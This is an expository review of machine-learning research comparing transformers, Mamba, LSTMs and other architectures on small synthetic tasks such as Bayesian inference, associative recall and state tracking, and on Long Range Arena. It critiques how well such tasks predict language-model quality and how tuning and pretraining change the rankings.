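The task had five states and five signals. Every sequence began with new values for T and E, which the network had to read and apply. A transformer tuned for this task and trained on sequences of 20 signals had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits at that length. The error rose to 0.013 bits at length 30 and 0.029 bits at length 50. These errors are still small, so the network had probably learned a general updating rule rather than 20 separate calculations.

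A variant without attention in its top two layers did much worse on long sequences. Its error was 0.0016 bits at length 20 but 1.79 bits at length 50 (complete uncertainty between five states is 2.32 bits). Both networks would have looked excellent if tested only at the training length.

In the regression task, the network has to give the posterior prediction for a noisy linear relationship. A transformer with 857,000 weights came much closer to the exact answer than a network without attention, with a divergence of 0.034 nats (another unit of information) compared with 0.22. In the associative recall task, the network is given 64 cue-target pairs, then one of the cues again, and has to produce its target. The transformer was right every time, but this task has little to do with uncertainty because there is only one right answer.

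*Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar result for empirical Bayes problems, in which one estimates many unknown quantities from noisy data without knowing how those quantities are distributed. In cases simple enough to compute the exact Bayesian estimate, a pretrained transformer came very close to it. Together these results are strong evidence that ordinary training can teach a transformer to make nearly correct Bayesian predictions on new problems from a known source. They do not show how often a transformer trained on something else will do so.

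### Three inference primitives

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested Mamba, an LSTM, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Mamba is a state-space model in which the current token affects how the state changes, so the network can learn what to keep. An LSTM is an older recurrent network with adjustable gates that control what it stores and discards. The MLP received all the earlier tokens at once but had neither attention nor a running state.

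They explain the results with three "inference primitives", or basic operations. Belief accumulation means combining evidence about something that stays fixed, such as a bijection. Belief transport means carrying probabilities forward as the hidden state changes, as in the weather example. Random-access binding means retrieving stored information by its content, as in recall.

| Architecture | Bijection error (bits) | Hidden-state error (bits) | Recall accuracy | Primitives it is said to have |
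|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% | All three |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% | Accumulation, transport |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% (chance) | Accumulation |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance | None |

The bijection task only requires a network to remember which of 20 outputs have appeared, which takes 20 bits, so an LSTM's success is unsurprising. Attention suits recall because it compares a cue directly with every earlier token. But the comparison has only one task for each primitive, and the researchers used the scores on that task to decide which architectures have the primitive. Their claim that the taxonomy predicts performance means little until it predicts results on new tasks.

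The scores are also a poor basis for ranking architectures. The transformer in the table had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden-state task, about 650 times that of the tuned transformer. Aggarwal and colleagues report about 2.7 million weights for both networks, although the dimensions they list for the tuned one imply about 7 million. Whether the improvement came from size or tuning, changing the transformer's details reduced the error far more than replacing it with Mamba, which only halved the error.

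If inputs never repeat in the bijection task, as its description specifies, a network that ignored every pair and always gave each of the 20 outputs equal probability would have an average error of about 1.1 bits. The MLP's average error was 1.85 bits. A network that does worse than a constant answer has probably not trained properly, so the MLP's failure is weak evidence about what MLPs can learn.

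All the architectures used the same training settings on each task, but settings that suit a transformer may not suit an LSTM. The LSTM did no better than the MLP on hidden states, and it is unclear whether it would have learned the task with other settings.

Mamba scored 97.8 per cent on recall, where chance was 0.5 per cent, so a Mamba network can clearly retrieve information by its content. This makes the score the most questionable reason for saying that an architecture lacks a primitive. The result supports only the narrow claim that transformers learned this task faster and more completely with this training. Mamba needed 2.5 times as many passes through the training data.

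A fixed-size state must eventually fail at recall as the list of pairs grows, but the errors here probably arose because Mamba had not learned to use its state reliably, not because it ran out of space. A chance rate of 0.5 per cent implies about 200 possible targets. If there are about as many cues, 64 pairs take roughly 1,000 bits to store, and a Mamba network of this size would normally have thousands of numbers in its state. Aggarwal and colleagues say that their results describe what each architecture achieved under standard training, "not absolute capability limits". They cite work in which different starting weights improved Mamba's copying, and recall scores can also depend heavily on the learning rate.

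The paper nevertheless attributes transformers' dominance in reasoning to their having all three primitives. This is a claim about large models, and none of the paper's experiments test it. Transformers may also dominate because they are easy to train in parallel on modern chips and because engineers have spent years improving them. To separate these explanations, researchers could train large language models of several architectures with equal compute and check whether the ones that do better on the three small tasks also reason better.

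### Choosing between kinds of rule

The kind of rule is fixed in all of these tasks, but *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) makes it uncertain. For each sequence, a program chooses with equal probability between any bijection of the numbers 0 to 15 and a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around to 0 after 15.

Suppose the first three pairs are 2 → 5, 9 → 12 and 14 → 1, which all fit "add 3". The first pair is equally likely under both kinds of rule. Given that pair, a rotation is certain to produce the other two, while a random bijection has a 1/15 × 1/14 chance, or 1 in 210. The posterior probability of a rotation is therefore 210/211, or 99.5 per cent. The correct entropy for the next output is 0.056 bits, compared with 3.7 bits if the rule were known to be a random bijection.

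A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned this with an average error of 0.12 bits. It failed, with an error of 1.28 bits, when the program gave the numbers new symbols in every sequence, even though each sequence started with a key to the symbols. A network with 316 million weights still had an error of 1.17 bits. When the symbols were unfamiliar but kept the same meaning throughout training, the error was 0.009 bits, so the changing meanings caused the difficulty.

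To find the cause, Dalal and colleagues trained one network only to translate symbols with the key, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy within 1,500 steps. Another network, which had to use the key and then add a number, reached 18.6 per cent after 150,000 steps, when guessing would give 6.25 per cent. Networks could learn to read the key and to do the arithmetic, but they did not learn to combine the two.

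When the special rule was an involution, which swaps numbers in pairs (if 3 goes to 8, then 8 goes to 3), the network's error was about 0.01 bits with or without new symbols. The network only has to detect that an input appeared earlier as an output. But the networks failed on rules of the form y = ax + b, with the result wrapping around at 17, even with ordinary numbers. The error was 1.11 bits with 2.8 million weights and 1.12 with 25 million.

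Dalal and colleagues do not call this impossible, and their rotation experiment gives a reason for caution. One network made no progress on rotations for 80,000 steps and then suddenly learned them, so they would have recorded a failure if they had stopped earlier. For the y = ax + b rules, they tried neither longer training nor the gradual change in the mix of problems that had sped up learning on rotations.

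This failure also counts against the 2025 paper's claim that a model which cannot do Bayesian inference in these controlled settings "cannot do so in natural language". Small transformers could not learn to recognise y = ax + b, yet large language models with the same architecture can do far harder mathematics than fitting a line to two points. The large models have far more training and can write out intermediate steps, whereas the small networks had to answer at once. Failure on a small task is therefore weak evidence about what the same architecture can do in a language model.

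### Attempts to reach language models

Dalal and colleagues also gave the involution task to five commercial language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' entropy errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits, compared with 0.011 bits for the small transformer trained on the task. The researchers treat the gap as only a rough indication, because they had to estimate the commercial models' probabilities from the five most likely tokens or from 20 sampled answers.

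A more serious problem is that the prompt specified only that the function was a bijection. The answer scored as correct was based on a 50 per cent prior probability of an involution. The small transformer had learned this prior from its training data, but the commercial models had no access to it. Only about one in ten million bijections of 16 numbers is an involution of this kind, so a perfect Bayesian who thought all bijections equally likely would not expect one and would score badly on this test.

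Two companion papers from 2025 approach language models through their internal workings. In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) work out how one step of training changes a single attention mechanism. The change in the score that token i gives to token j is

Δsᵢⱼ = −η αᵢⱼ (bᵢⱼ − b̄ᵢ),

where η is the learning rate, αᵢⱼ is the current attention weight, bᵢⱼ is the rate at which the loss rises with more attention to j, and b̄ᵢ is the weighted average of b over all the tokens. Training thus shifts attention towards tokens that help more than average. The equation follows from calculus and holds for any data, so it cannot by itself explain why a network would become Bayesian. The paper adds some toy simulations, and its extension to architectures such as Mamba is a conjecture.

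The other companion paper, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), looks in language models for a pattern the researchers had seen inside their small transformers. In those transformers, the vectors that attention combines in the last layer lay mostly along one direction, and a vector's position along it tracked the network's uncertainty. The researchers found partial versions of this pattern in language models with 410 million to about 47 billion weights. The pattern varied a good deal from model to model, and they advise caution in extrapolating from their small networks to all such models.

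Another test measured behaviour, using prompts that contained up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a word to label. The models' entropies differed from the calculated Bayesian values by 0.23 to 0.59 bits, which is a lot when an even choice between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit. But the calculation ignores the meanings of the words. A model that uses its knowledge of English to label a word will depart from the calculated values for a good reason, so these errors are hard to interpret.

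The most informative experiment removed the uncertainty direction from five layers of Pythia-410M, the smallest of the models. The correlation between position along that direction and the model's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the match between its answers and the Bayesian values changed by less than 1 per cent. Removing a random direction slightly improved the match. The researchers conclude that the pattern reflects the computation but does not carry it out. So finding the same pattern in a small transformer and a large language model is not enough to show that both reach their answers in the same way.

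## Recall and copying tasks as predictors of language-model quality

Aggarwal and colleagues ranked architectures on three small tasks but did not train language models with the same architectures to see whether the ranking held. Researchers looking for alternatives to the transformer that need less computation have made that comparison, mostly with associative recall. Predicting ordinary text often requires this skill. For instance, once an article has mentioned Tim Rice, a later "Tim" makes "Rice" a very likely next word.

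### What a recall task demands

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, give a small example with several queries:

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

Each letter is a key and the digit after it is its value, so the right answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. A program draws new pairs for every sequence, so a network cannot do well by memorising pairs during training.

Unlike a transformer, which keeps every token, a recurrent network has to store the pairs in its fixed-size state before it knows which ones it will need. In one common design, linear attention, the state is a grid of numbers S. For each pair the network adds v kᵀ to S, where k and v are lists of numbers that represent the key and the value. To look up key kⱼ, it computes

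S kⱼ = vⱼ (kⱼ·kⱼ) + Σ vᵢ (kᵢ·kⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other pairs. The first term is the right value and the second is interference. The interference disappears if the keys are at right angles to one another, but in a space of d dimensions only d directions can be. With 64 numbers per key, a network can store 64 pairs cleanly, and after that they start to blur. It can often tolerate some blurring, because it only has to pick out the nearest token.

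Gated convolutions, another alternative to attention, have a different difficulty. A convolution adds up earlier tokens with weights that depend only on how far back each one is. A gate then multiplies the result by numbers computed from the input. In the example above, the value is 9 tokens back when the query is A, 7 back for C, F and E, and 15 back for B, and these distances change in the next sequence, so no single set of weights suits them all. Attention avoids this problem because it computes its weights from the tokens.

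### Tracing a perplexity gap to recall

Early tests suggested that gated convolutions were good at recall. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) introduced a gated convolution called Hyena and tested it on recall in sequences of 30,000 tokens. Hyena was right every time, while a transformer was right only 32.4 per cent of the time. According to the appendix, the training set had only 2,000 examples, too few for transformers at that length, and transformers easily solved shorter versions of the task. The paper also reported that rankings on its small tasks matched rankings on The Pile, a large public collection of text, where Hyena equalled a GPT-style transformer.

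Later that year, Arora and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They trained 17 language models on The Pile across five architectures, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and used a more modern transformer as the baseline. At about 360 million weights, the transformer had a perplexity of 9.44 and Hyena had 10.07.

To find out where the difference came from, they needed to know which tokens required recall. They used a simple rule, which counted a token if it completed a pair of consecutive tokens that had already appeared in the same text. They excluded pairs that had appeared more than 1,250 times in the training data, such as "of the", because a model could have memorised those. The rule picked out 6.4 per cent of tokens. The share of the gap due to recall is then

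share = 0.064 × (difference in log perplexity on recall tokens) / (difference in log perplexity on all tokens).

A Hyena model with 158 million weights had a perplexity of 5.00 on recall tokens, against 2.16 for a transformer with 125 million, a difference of 0.84 in log perplexity. Recall tokens made up 6.4 per cent of all tokens, so they contributed about 0.054 (0.064 × 0.84) to the overall difference. On all tokens the perplexities were 11.60 and 11.01, a log difference of 0.052. Recall therefore accounts for the whole gap, and Hyena was slightly better on the remaining tokens. Across designs, recall accounted for an average of 82 per cent of the gap, but for H3, another gated convolution, it accounted for 66 per cent at the larger size.

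The weakness on recall was large. A transformer with 70 million weights had a perplexity of 2.41 on recall tokens, while a Hyena model with 1.4 billion had 3.43. This weakness was harder to see in the overall perplexity of larger models, where the gap between the transformer and its closest rival fell from 2.14 points at 70 million weights to 0.35 at 360 million.

These figures are correlations, but Arora and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to showing the cause. They added attention to three layers of a plain gated convolution with about 160 million weights and a perplexity of 12.90. When the attention worked only on tokens that had already appeared in the text, perplexity fell to 11.06, almost level with the transformer's 11.01. When it worked on randomly chosen tokens, perplexity fell only to 12.13. So the model had specifically lacked recall, and a small amount of attention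 on repeated tokens supplied it.

The earlier recall tests did not detect this because they had one query, always in the same position, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues designed a harder test with several queries and a vocabulary of 8,192. Two-layer transformers with a width of 64 solved it for sequences of up to 512 tokens, whereas gated convolutions scored above 90 per cent only when their width was at least the length of the sequence. This agrees with the results on The Pile, but the researchers designed the test after seeing those results, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The results also mean that two tests that share a name and seem to measure the same skill can rank architectures in opposite orders.

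### Mechanistic Architecture Design

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tried to predict language-model quality more directly in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*. They hypothesized that a model's quality depends mainly on how efficiently its architecture handles a range of small token-manipulation tasks. They chose six of these tasks and called the procedure Mechanistic Architecture Design (MAD).

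| Task | What the network has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-context recall | Look up a value by its key | After "a b d e f g", the query "a" gives "b" |
| Fuzzy recall | Do the same when keys and values are one to three tokens long | The key "d a f" gives "e g" |
| Noisy recall | Do the same with irrelevant tokens mixed in | "a b h d e f g i", where "h" and "i" are noise |
| Selective copying | Repeat the meaningful tokens in order and skip the blanks | "a c _ t _" gives "a c t" |
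| Compression | Pack a sequence into one token's representation, from which a small decoder can recover any position | From the packed "a e c b", recover the third token, "c" |
| Memorisation | Learn fixed pairs that never appear in the input | "a" always gives "b" |

They tested 21 architectures, each with only two blocks of layers and a width of 128. Each score was the average accuracy over several levels of difficulty. To make recall harder, for example, they lengthened the sequences from 128 tokens to 1,024, and separately cut the training set from 12,800 sequences to 800.

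To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave every architecture without attention a total state of 4,096 numbers, because a bigger memory improves recall in any design. This left Mamba with only a quarter of its usual state per channel. They also trained each network with three learning rates and two settings of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and kept the best run.

Hybrid architectures, which alternate attention with another kind of layer, did best. On average, their accuracy was 8.1 per cent higher than that of architectures with only one kind of layer. Adding a mixture of experts, in which only a few of several small subnetworks process each token, raised accuracy by a further 1.7 per cent.

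Poli and colleagues then trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, on The Pile. Comparing architectures at a single size can be unfair, because some do better as small models trained on more text. So for each of several computing budgets, they trained models of different sizes, with less text for the larger ones, and estimated the lowest perplexity each architecture could reach. Hybrids again did best, and the best mix had attention in about a quarter of the layers.

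The clearest evidence for the method comes from successive versions of Hyena. The researchers divided its state into separate heads, added attention layers, replaced the feed-forward layers with a mixture of experts, and then used a similar routing scheme inside Hyena. Versions that scored higher on the small tasks also had lower perplexity as language models, and the relationship was roughly linear at every computing budget. Tests that take minutes could therefore be used to identify changes that also helped in models thousands of times larger.

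This is good evidence for claims about how architectures rank within a family. It is less novel, because earlier work already suggested that adding attention or a mixture of experts would help. The evidence is also narrower than the number of language models suggests, because the correlation is between designs, and most of the 500 runs were different sizes and budgets of about eight main designs.

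Poli and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship was noisier between families. They repeated the analysis for Mamba, but compared only the standard version and one hybrid, and two models would fall in the expected order half the time by chance. Memorisation scores had no association with perplexity, but almost every architecture did about equally well on that task, so it could not have separated good language models from bad ones even if memorisation matters a lot in practice.

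The most serious limit appeared when a subset of the architectures processed single bytes instead of the usual tokens. The transformer then had much higher perplexity than the alternatives, including Hyena and Mamba without any attention. MAD gives each architecture one overall score, so its ranking cannot match both the token-based and the byte-based order of the language models. The ranking is therefore specific to a way of preparing the text as well as to a family of designs.

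Later researchers who adopt a test can easily overlook such conditions. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) uses MAD to compare new recurrent designs and describes MAD's rankings as predictive of performance in large-scale language modelling. That is reasonable for modest changes to one design, but somebody would have to repeat the comparison with language models before assuming it holds for a new family.

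### When a failed test shows poor tuning

In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) trained networks more than 3,000 times to see how much the learning rate affects recall scores. A network learns too slowly when the rate is too low, and training becomes unstable when it is too high.

Two-layer transformers solved the several-query task over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most rates but almost perfectly within a narrow window. Arora and colleagues had tried four learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01. If four rates are evenly spaced over that range on a logarithmic scale, each is 4.6 times the one before, so a narrow window can easily fall between them. With a finer search, Mamba could recall from sequences much longer than its width, which earlier experiments had suggested it could not do.

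Even after tuning, narrow Hyena networks did much worse than transformers, and a one-layer Hyena had to be wider than the sequence was long. The earlier conclusion about gated convolutions is therefore better supported than any similar conclusion about Mamba. Nobody could have inferred this from the original scores, because a badly tuned network and an incapable one both score zero.

The shape of a network also affects how well it copies. In one copying task, a transformer with 150 million weights reproduced strings perfectly, while a Mamba network with 12 layers, a width of 1,024 and 80 million weights got none right. Researchers often match the number of weights to make a comparison fair, and one way to do this is to add layers. Mamba scored 16 per cent with 24 layers and 150 million weights, but 100 per cent with the same number of weights arranged in 12 layers with a width of 1,408. Mamba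 has to hold the whole string in its state to copy it, and a wider network has a larger state.

With only one layer, the ranking on recall reverses. Mamba scored 99 per cent and attention 2 per cent. Attention normally needs two layers for the task. The first copies information about each key into the token after it, and the second searches for the token that follows the queried key. A single layer cannot do the copying before the search. When Okpekpe and Orvieto added a short convolution, which mixes each token with its neighbours, one-layer attention also reached 99 per cent. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) studies similar additions under the name Canon layers. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) reports the same pattern on a harder version of recall, in which a key's value depends on the context. Most recurrent networks nearly solved it with one layer, while the transformer needed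 two.

Results about individual components can be just as fragile. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind *Zoology*) found that Mamba could not learn recall without its short convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto removed the same component and still got 98 per cent. One group used a single query and trained for 16 passes through the data, while the other used several queries and 50 passes, and either difference might explain the disagreement. Arora, Rathi and colleagues also found that Mamba could learn another recall task without the convolution, one in which keys and values need not be adjacent. It would therefore be too broad to claim that Mamba needs the convolution for all recall.

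Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can represent. That goes too far, because a fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of information. But they are right that a low score reflects the training procedure as well as the architecture, so it is evidence of an architectural limit only after a thorough search for better settings.

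Sensitivity to the learning rate is a drawback for a developer choosing a design, because nobody can afford to train a large language model hundreds of times to find the right setting. Okpekpe and Orvieto leave the question of whether Mamba is equally sensitive as a language model to future work. This sensitivity may also have affected MAD, which used only three learning rates. Poli and colleagues suggest that unsuitable settings may explain part of the noise between families.

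### Tasklets and the failure of attention at state tracking

In *Tasklets* (November 2026), Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues tested 24 architectures on 16 small tasks that earlier papers had used separately. The networks had about 144,000 to 214,000 weights, and most had two layers. One training run took about seven minutes on a consumer graphics card.

The recall and copying results mostly agree with earlier work. Attention did best, and some linear recurrent networks with a "delta rule" came close. A delta-rule network looks up what its state holds for a key, then replaces it, at least partly, with the new value, which reduces the interference described above. LSTMs and GRUs, which have similar designs, did badly.

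The ranking was very different on state tracking. One task requires a running total that keeps only the last digit, so the inputs 2, 7, 5, 9 should give 2, 9, 4, 3. In the other, each input rearranges five objects, and the network has to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. Attention and the linear recurrent networks scored close to zero, while LSTMs and GRUs did much better.

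Attention is central to the leading language models, which can add up a column of figures. The scoring partly explains near-zero results on the state-tracking tasks, because an answer counts only if every position in a sequence of about 128 is right. A network that got each position right 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get a whole sequence right only 0.97¹²⁸, or 2 per cent, of the time. A score near zero can therefore come from a network that makes occasional mistakes as well as from one that has not learned the task at all.

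Depth also matters. An LSTM updates its state once per token, so it performs 128 sequential steps on 128 tokens. A transformer processes all the tokens at once and performs only as many sequential steps as it has layers. It could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but 128 rearrangements need seven rounds of this, and the transformers in *Tasklets* had two layers. There are theoretical reasons to think that no transformer of fixed depth can do this task in one pass for sequences of every length, but we can infer little from this about how a deep model would do on a sequence of ordinary length.

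The small networks in *Tasklets*, like those in the Bayesian experiments, had to answer in a single pass, without writing down intermediate results. By contrast, a language model that has already written "2, 9, 4" only needs to add 9 to 4 and keep the last digit to get 3.

Some of the failures may also depend on settings. Zuhri and colleagues used three learning rates and one random seed, and stopped training after at most 12,500 steps. The small transformer that learned rotations in the Bayesian experiments made no progress for 80,000 steps before it succeeded. One of the 24 architectures, Gated DeltaProduct, comes from work intended to improve state tracking, but Zuhri and colleagues ran it without negative eigenvalues, which let a network multiply part of its state by −1. For example, a network can track whether a light is on by flipping the sign of a stored value each time someone presses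 the switch. Multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 only makes the stored value fade. The low score is therefore poor evidence about what Gated DeltaProduct can do with negative eigenvalues.

The LSTMs' success is easier to interpret because no later experiment with better tuning could overturn it. It shows that a very small LSTM can learn to track state over more than a hundred steps. LSTMs would not necessarily make better language models, though, because they failed at recall, which matters a great deal for predicting text.

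Real tasks often need both recall and state tracking. Someone reading a computer program may have to follow a variable through several changes and then use it to find an item in a list. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a language model that combines attention with recurrent layers, includes a test of this kind. The network reads a list of bits and some variables that hold positions in the list, follows a series of swaps between the variables, and then gives the bit at the position one variable ends up holding. Separate scores on recall and state tracking would not show whether a network could do this. Similarly, the small transformers in the rotation experiment could read a key and do arithmetic but did not learn to do one after the other.

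### Screening out architectures

*CogScale* (Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut, 2026) proposes using small tasks to decide which architectures deserve large-scale training. Bendi-Ouis and colleagues argue that trying to scale up a design is "both futile and environmentally costly" if it cannot solve basic tasks or come close to a standard transformer. Their benchmark has 14 tasks, including copying, sorting, matching brackets and forecasting a chaotic system. Researchers can adjust the difficulty, unlike in Long Range Arena, an older benchmark with fixed tasks. They tested seven architectures with about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 weights, using five learning rates and ten random seeds for most architectures.

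They judged transformers, Mamba and xLSTM (a modern extension of the LSTM) legitimate candidates for training on large amounts of text. They judged LSTMs unlikely to succeed, along with echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are random and never change.

Their own results for associative recall do not support such a clear division. The figures below are the lowest error rates each architecture achieved in any run on the harder version of the task.

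| Architecture | Lowest error | Verdict in CogScale |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (decoder only) | 67% | Suitable |
| Echo state network | 76% | Unsuitable |
| xLSTM | 85% | Suitable |
| Mamba | 91% | Suitable |
| LSTM | 91% | Unsuitable |

Mamba and the LSTM tied, and an architecture the researchers rejected did better than two they accepted. Every architecture would fail a strict test based on this task alone. Yet Okpekpe and Orvieto found that small two-layer transformers could recall 64 pairs perfectly, far more than the handful in CogScale, so the transformer's failure in CogScale must come from its size or its training. Training stopped after ten passes through the data without improvement, which would cut off any network that learns suddenly after a long plateau.

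The amount of training data also affected the results. Mamba's lowest error on selective copying was 21 per cent on the easier version and zero on the harder one, which had more training examples. Anyone who screened architectures with the easier version would have underestimated Mamba.

The verdict also depends on which tasks the screen includes. The LSTM did badly in CogScale partly because it was poor at copying and sorting. A screen built from the state-tracking tasks in *Tasklets* would keep the LSTM and reject the transformer and Mamba. The transformer has been by far the most successful architecture for language, so a promising design clearly does not have to pass every basic task.

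Bendi-Ouis and colleagues could more defensibly argue that a screen can save money even if it makes mistakes. Suppose a laboratory has 25 new designs, of which 5 would make good language models. If the screen passes 4 of the good ones and 5 of the 20 bad ones, the laboratory trains 9 large models instead of 25 and loses one good design. That may well be worthwhile. If only 1 of the 9 designs it passes is good, the laboratory would do better to train 9 chosen at random, which would include 1.8 good ones on average.

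Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. To find out, researchers would have to train some of the rejected designs as language models, and neither CogScale nor *Tasklets* includes any language-model training. Poli and colleagues used their small tasks to narrow down the candidates before the expensive runs, so their results also contain little information about how many good designs such a screen rejects.

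## Long Range Arena and the effect of pretraining on rankings

Some recall tasks ranked architectures in roughly the order of their perplexity as language models. Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six tasks with long inputs, produced a ranking that largely disappeared once researchers improved the transformers and added pretraining, which developers normally use. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark to compare versions of the transformer that need less computation, because researchers had tested each new version on tasks of their own choosing.

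| Task | What the network has to do | Input length |
|---|---|---|
| ListOps | Work out nested operations on digits, e.g. [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0] gives 4 | Up to 2,000 symbols |
| Text | Decide whether a film review is positive or negative | Up to 4,000 bytes |
| Retrieval | Decide whether there is a citation link between two research papers | 4,000 bytes each |
| Image | Sort small grey pictures into ten classes | 1,024 pixels |
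| Pathfinder | Decide whether a dashed line connects two dots | 1,024 pixels |
| Path-X | Do the same in a larger picture | 16,384 pixels |

The network receives each picture as a single line of pixels, with no information about where one row ends and the next begins. It must also start from random weights and learn each task only from that task's examples. Tay and colleagues ruled out pretraining because earlier papers had not separated the benefits of a design from the benefits of pretraining it, and so that researchers without industrial computing budgets could take part.

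The standard transformer averaged 54.4 per cent on the first five tasks, and the best of ten versions designed to use less computation averaged 55.0. No network did better than guessing on Path-X. With scores this close, the ranking depended heavily on the choice of tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) found that leaving out ListOps replaced two of the top three designs. Tay and colleagues, who created Long Range Arena, warned that more tuning might change the ranking.

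### The lead of state-space models

*Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) then introduced S4, a state-space model that averaged 86.1 per cent across all six tasks. The transformer averaged 53.7, counting Path-X as 50. S4 scored 96.4 per cent on Path-X, which no earlier model had learned at all. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) reported a slightly higher average, 87.4, for S5, one of its successors.

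Many researchers concluded that state-space models were better than transformers at handling long inputs, and cited the transformer's low scores as a reason to develop new architectures. That conclusion goes well beyond the benchmark's six tasks, and the S4 paper already contained a reason to doubt it. S4 led the transformer by 32 points on the benchmark but was slightly worse at predicting text. On WikiText-103, a standard language-modelling test, S4 had a perplexity of 20.95, compared with 20.5 for a transformer of about the same size.

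### Pretraining on the task's own inputs

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, noticed that transformers did badly on Long Range Arena even though pretrained transformers were very good at summarising documents and completing code. They repeated the experiments, but trained each network to predict the task's own inputs before training it on the labels. In the main version, they hid half the pixels of each picture, 15 per cent of the bytes of each text or 10 per cent of the symbols in each ListOps problem, and the network had to fill them in. They used no outside data, so no architecture could benefit from a better collection of text.

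Pretraining transformers of the original sizes raised their average score from 53.7 to 81.3 per cent and their Path-X score from chance to 88 per cent. Amos and colleagues then tried larger transformers with rotary embeddings, a common way of encoding how far apart two tokens are, and also pretrained S4.

| Task | Original transformer | Larger transformer, no pretraining | Larger transformer, pretrained | S4, no pretraining | S4, pretrained |
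|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.4 | 47.9 | 61.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Text | 64.3 | 79.1 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 90.3 |
| Retrieval | 57.5 | 82.3 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.7 |
| Image | 42.4 | 75.0 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| Pathfinder | 71.4 | 76.6 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
| Path-X | 50 (chance) | 84.7 | 93.0 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| Average | 53.7 | 74.3 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 86.9 |

(The paper gives 86.75 as the last average, but the six scores average 86.9.)

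S4 led the original transformer by 32.4 points and the larger one by 11.8, but its lead was only 0.7 when S4 and the transformer were both pretrained. Almost two thirds of the gap closed before any pretraining, because Amos and colleagues used a better transformer. The S4 paper had taken its transformer scores from Tay and colleagues, who used shared settings for all their models instead of tuning each one. Amos and colleagues' emphasis on pretraining is still reasonable, because pretraining alone raised the original transformer by 28 points. The gains from pretraining and from the better transformer overlap, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

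The extra computing that pretraining takes does not explain the gain. In one comparison, Amos and colleagues held the total number of passes through the data constant and used a fifth of them for pretraining. The transformer's score rose from 79.1 to 90.2 on text and from 75.0 to 84.5 on images, while S4's changed by 2 points or less.

### Why S4 started ahead

The text task has 25,000 training reviews with yes-or-no labels, and the original transformer used for it had about 19 million weights. A network that large can fit so few labels in many ways, most of which fail on new reviews. Tay and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting on the image task, where one efficient transformer classified 97 per cent of its training images correctly but only 39 per cent of new ones.

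When data are this scarce, much depends on an architecture's inductive bias, the kinds of solution it favours before it has seen any data. An S4 layer computes

yₙ = Σ Kₖ uₙ₋ₖ, where Kₖ = C Aᵏ B.

Here uₙ₋ₖ is the input k places back, Kₖ is the weight it receives, and A, B and C are grids of trainable numbers. Gu and colleagues chose starting values for A that would make the layer retain information about past inputs. With these values, the weights fade slowly with distance. On an earlier task of reading handwritten digits pixel by pixel, using them instead of random values raised accuracy from 60 to 98 per cent.

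A transformer starts with much weaker assumptions about position. In a picture 32 pixels wide, it has to learn that the pixel 32 places later is directly below the current one. Tay and colleagues raised the transformer's image score from 42 to 75 per cent by putting a small convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels, at its input. Zimerman and Wolf narrowed the gap on the benchmark in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers* (2023) by building smoothness and a preference for nearby tokens into attention, without adding trainable weights.

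Pretraining lets a network learn the structure of its inputs from the inputs themselves. A 2,000-byte review has only one label, but hiding 15 per cent of its bytes gives the network 300 predictions to learn from. After S4 was pretrained on Path-X, whose images are 128 pixels wide, Amos and colleagues found that the peaks in its weights lined up with the image width. The network had apparently learned which pixels lay above one another.

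They also tested this explanation by giving S4 random starting values. Without pretraining, its average on four of the tasks fell from 82.9 to 74.3 per cent. With pretraining, the randomly initialized version was only about 2 points behind. The architecture was the same in each case, so this is good evidence that pretraining can replace most of what S4's designers built into its starting values.

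This can also be done without a separate pretraining stage. In *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on more varied examples. In ListOps, for instance, they shuffled the numbers inside each operation, which does not change the answer. For the text tasks, they had the network fill in hidden bytes while it learned the labels. Their transformer averaged 85.7 per cent on the five tasks other than Path-X, compared with 65.0 without these techniques. The best published model, MEGA, which combines attention with a moving average, averaged 86.3.

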